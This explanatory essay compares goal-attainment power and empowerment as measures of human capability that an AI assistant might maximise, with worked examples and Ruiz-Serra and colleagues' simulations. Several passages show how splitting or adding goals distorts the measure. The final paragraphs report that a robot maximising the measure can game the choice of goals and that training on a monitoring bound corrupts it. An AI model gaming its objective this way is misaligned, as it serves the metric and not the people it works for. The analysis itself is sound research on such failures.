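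For a single goal, the claim is largely right. Nobody can multiply Ana's C for the garden by ten, because 1 means she is there and 0 means she can't get there. Differences in γ can still make the same prospect look better for a patient person. The population rule also helps, because with coverage each person's term 2^(−ξI) lies between 0 and 1, so no single person's gain, however large, can change the sum of these terms by more than 1.

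However, power adds up C over a person's goals, and nothing limits how many goals a modeller can list. Someone with a million attainable goals has about 20 bits, while someone with eight has 3. Under P, the danger is the opposite of a utility monster, because the assistant gives nearly all of its attention to the person with the shorter list.

The range also doesn't make different goals equally important. A C of 0.9 means Ana would very probably get what she wanted, but it doesn't measure how much she would mind not getting it. Two people with identical capabilities can therefore still have very different things at stake.

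### Splitting goals into variants

Suppose the modeller describes each of Ben's goals in k variants, and he could attain any variant as reliably as the original goal. The sum then has k equal terms in place of each old one, so his power becomes

log₂(k·Σ C^ζ) = I + log₂ k.

His term under P becomes 2^(−ξ(I + log₂ k)), which is the old term divided by k^ξ. Eight variants add 3 bits and, with ξ = 1, divide his term by eight, as his eight inks did.

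If the goals are Ana's 25 squares and Ben's eight records, all attainable with certainty, a small gain in bits counts 3.1 times as much for Ben as for Ana. If each record is instead described as four separate goals, one for each of four kinds of paper, the ratio falls to 0.78. If an assistant could split each of everybody's goals into k variants, doing so would raise P by ξ·log₂ k without helping anyone.

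This kind of splitting adds only a constant, log₂ k, so it doesn't change how a sum of people's power ranks the assistant's options, but splitting only some goals can. Suppose Ben has eight attainable goals and the assistant can open either the library or the garden. If each place adds one goal, opening either is worth 0.17 bits. If the goal set lists ten ways of being in the garden, opening the garden is worth 1.17 bits.

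When nobody controls which variant occurs, splitting a goal lowers power instead. Suppose Ben has a perfect lamp, and a moth is nearby half the time. The modeller replaces "on" and "off" with four goals that also specify whether the moth is nearby. Ben can attain each with a probability of one half. With ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so his power falls from 1 bit to zero. Tracking the moth left his channel capacity unchanged, so in this respect goal-attainment power is more sensitive to trivial detail than empowerment is.

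The modeller might also count broad goals, since a goal can be any set of states. Every group of squares, such as all the squares near a window, would then be a goal for Ana, and every group of records would be a goal for Ben. Her 25 squares form about 33.6 million groups and his eight records form 255. That gives her 25 bits and him 8, so her lead grows from 1.64 bits to 17.

### Deriving the goals from the model's states

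Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this weakness in an appendix. They write that having to specify a goal set can lead to distortion through error or manipulation, for example because the set divides some goals into many more variations than others, or makes some much broader. Their alternative is to make every state in the world model a possible goal. If each state can be reached by only one route, power then follows from the recursive formula

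2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(s′)^ζ·2^I(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and Pr(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ when they try to. The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already attained. The same formula applies when several routes lead to the same state, and each possible continuation of the path then counts as a goal.

Over three steps without discounting, Ben has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 goals and 3.91 bits. Ana has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 goals and 7.29 bits. Nobody had to list what they might want, and the assistant no longer has to add up C goal by goal.

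Ben's power now depends on how the modeller chooses to describe the states, instead of on the modeller's choice of goals. If the model also records which of eight inks Ben picks when he starts writing, he has 1 + 16 × 7 = 113 goals and 6.82 bits, nearly 3 bits more than before. If it ignores ink but records whether a moth is nearby, and the moth comes and goes at random, his power drops to 2 bits with ζ = 2. Over twenty steps, recording the moth would reduce his power from 21 bits to 4.4.

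In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham considered a narrower version of this idea, in which each goal is a single final state. They thought it was too specific for complex environments and warned that the resulting goal set "would not behave well under world model refinements".

They had more success with goals that describe only part of the state. In the same paper, they trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door kept a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square this was, and the goal set contained every open square. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The designers had decided that only positions mattered, which was an easy choice in a world with one person and one door. The experiment also didn't test how the robot would compare people, since there was only one.

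### Using the same goal set for everyone

A shared goal set stops the modeller from giving Ben more variants than Ana. The modeller can also define goals by outcome, regardless of the means, so that "a friend knows the news" counts equally whether the person types the news or signs it.

Splitting goals can still favour one person over another, though. Suppose the shared set contains eight places and eight records. Ana can attain every place but no records, and Ben can attain every record but no places, so each has 3 bits. If the modeller splits each record into four variants, Ben has 5 bits and Ana still has 3, even though both are still measured against the same goal set. Splitting adds the same number of bits to everyone only if it multiplies everyone's sum by the same factor.

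Shared goals that would come true without anyone pursuing them cause a different error. C is the probability that a goal is attained when the person pursues it, whether or not the pursuit made any difference. Suppose Ana has eight attainable goals and Ben has two, so she leads by 2 bits. If the modeller gives both of them a hundred more goals that are certain to come true, such as the council emptying the bins, the totals become 108 and 102 and her lead shrinks to 0.08 bits. Someone who could influence nothing would have 6.64 bits from these hundred goals.

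Weighting the goals would solve part of the problem. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could replace the plain sum with an average over goals, weighted by how likely the person is to have each one. They propose this as a way for the assistant to learn what people want, but it would also make splitting a goal into variants harmless if the variants shared the original goal's weight. For example, four variants with a quarter of the weight each would contribute as much as the single goal did.

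The weights would have to cover a single list shared by everyone. If Ana and Ben each had their own list with weights adding up to 1, anyone who could attain everything on their list would score log₂ 1 = 0, however short the list, much as under the zero-one rule. Someone would still have to decide that four kinds of paper are variants of one goal while four towns are four goals.

### From attainment up to empowerment

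Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how goal-attainment power and empowerment are related. They connect them through a quantity they call goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that events take. If someone who didn't know Ana's goal watched everything that happened, goal revelation is how many bits they would learn about it on average. The paper proves that

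attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information conveyed by actions ≤ empowerment.

The attainment floor requires N equally likely goals, of which no path satisfies more than one and none is satisfied at the start. The observer guesses whichever goal the path satisfies. This guess is right at least as often as the average value of C^ζ, which is 2^I ÷ N, so the error rate is at most e = 1 − 2^I ÷ N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain somebody can remain if they guess right this often. It gives

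attainment floor = log₂ N − H(e) − e·log₂(N − 1),

where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is no better than random guessing, the floor is zero.

Suppose Ana wants either tea or coffee, and a machine gives her the drink she wants nine times in ten. With ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the machine's failures look the same whichever drink she ordered, the true revelation is 0.9 bits.

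The other two inequalities are easier to see. Ana's goal can affect events only through her actions, so events can't reveal more about her goal than about her actions. What events reveal about her actions when she pursues her goals can't exceed the maximum over every way of choosing those actions, which is her empowerment. In the world with four rooms and working doors, the attainment floor and revelation are both 2 bits and empowerment is 3.70. The extra 1.70 bits come from being able to choose when to enter a room, which doesn't help someone who only wants to be inside.

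A high value anywhere in the chain therefore guarantees high values above it, but not below it. On the toggle board, for example, revelation is zero even though empowerment is high. Revelation can also be high without attainment. Suppose someone rewires the drinks machine so that it gives Ana coffee whenever it would have given her tea, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the wiring learns as much about her goal as before, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but Ana never gets the drink she wants.

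Rewiring also leaves Ana's empowerment unchanged, because mutual information doesn't depend on how outcomes are labelled. That property made it possible to compare her squares with Ben's records, but here it means that empowerment doesn't reflect her complete failure to get the drink she wants. The example assumes that Ana keeps pressing the same button for that drink. If she learned about the swap and pressed the other one, she would recover her capability, so the result depends on the model of her behaviour as well as on the machine.

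### How often the measures agree

These examples were built to make the measures disagree. To see what happens in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to attain their goal. They used one step, no discounting, and ζ = 1.

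The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of revelation and an attainment floor of 0.274 bits. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the attainment floor did so in 41.8%. Random picks would have agreed 2% of the time. The floor always rises with goal-attainment power in this setting, so both are highest in the same state.

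Many of the disagreements were small. The state with the most revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation. The average rank correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

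Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their design favours agreement, because every outcome is a goal and nothing is rewired. Adding useless toggles could eliminate it. The simulation also ranks situations for the same person, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that one person's bits are worth the same as another's.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower bound on revelation, which allows goals to overlap. It requires only two figures, which a developer can estimate from records if they show which goal the person was pursuing and which goals were satisfied:

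revelation ≥ p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Here p is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q is the average share of all listed goals that come true, whether or not people intended them. Including q corrects for goals that would come true anyway. If every goal came true, p and q would both be 1 and the bound would be zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor a system but advise against training on it, because rewarding a system for its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

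The bound still depends on how finely the developer divides the goals. Suppose there are ten goals, people attain the one they pursue 90% of the time, and events satisfy two of the ten on average. Then q is 0.2 and the bound is 1.65 bits. If the developer splits each goal into two variants that can't both happen, and people still attain the variant they pursue 90% of the time, q falls to 0.1 and the bound rises to 2.54 bits.

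Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different family of goals gives different numbers. They add that a robot maximising goal-attainment power can game the choice of goals. They say a companion manuscript studies this failure and an architectural repair, but they don't give the manuscript's title or describe the repair.
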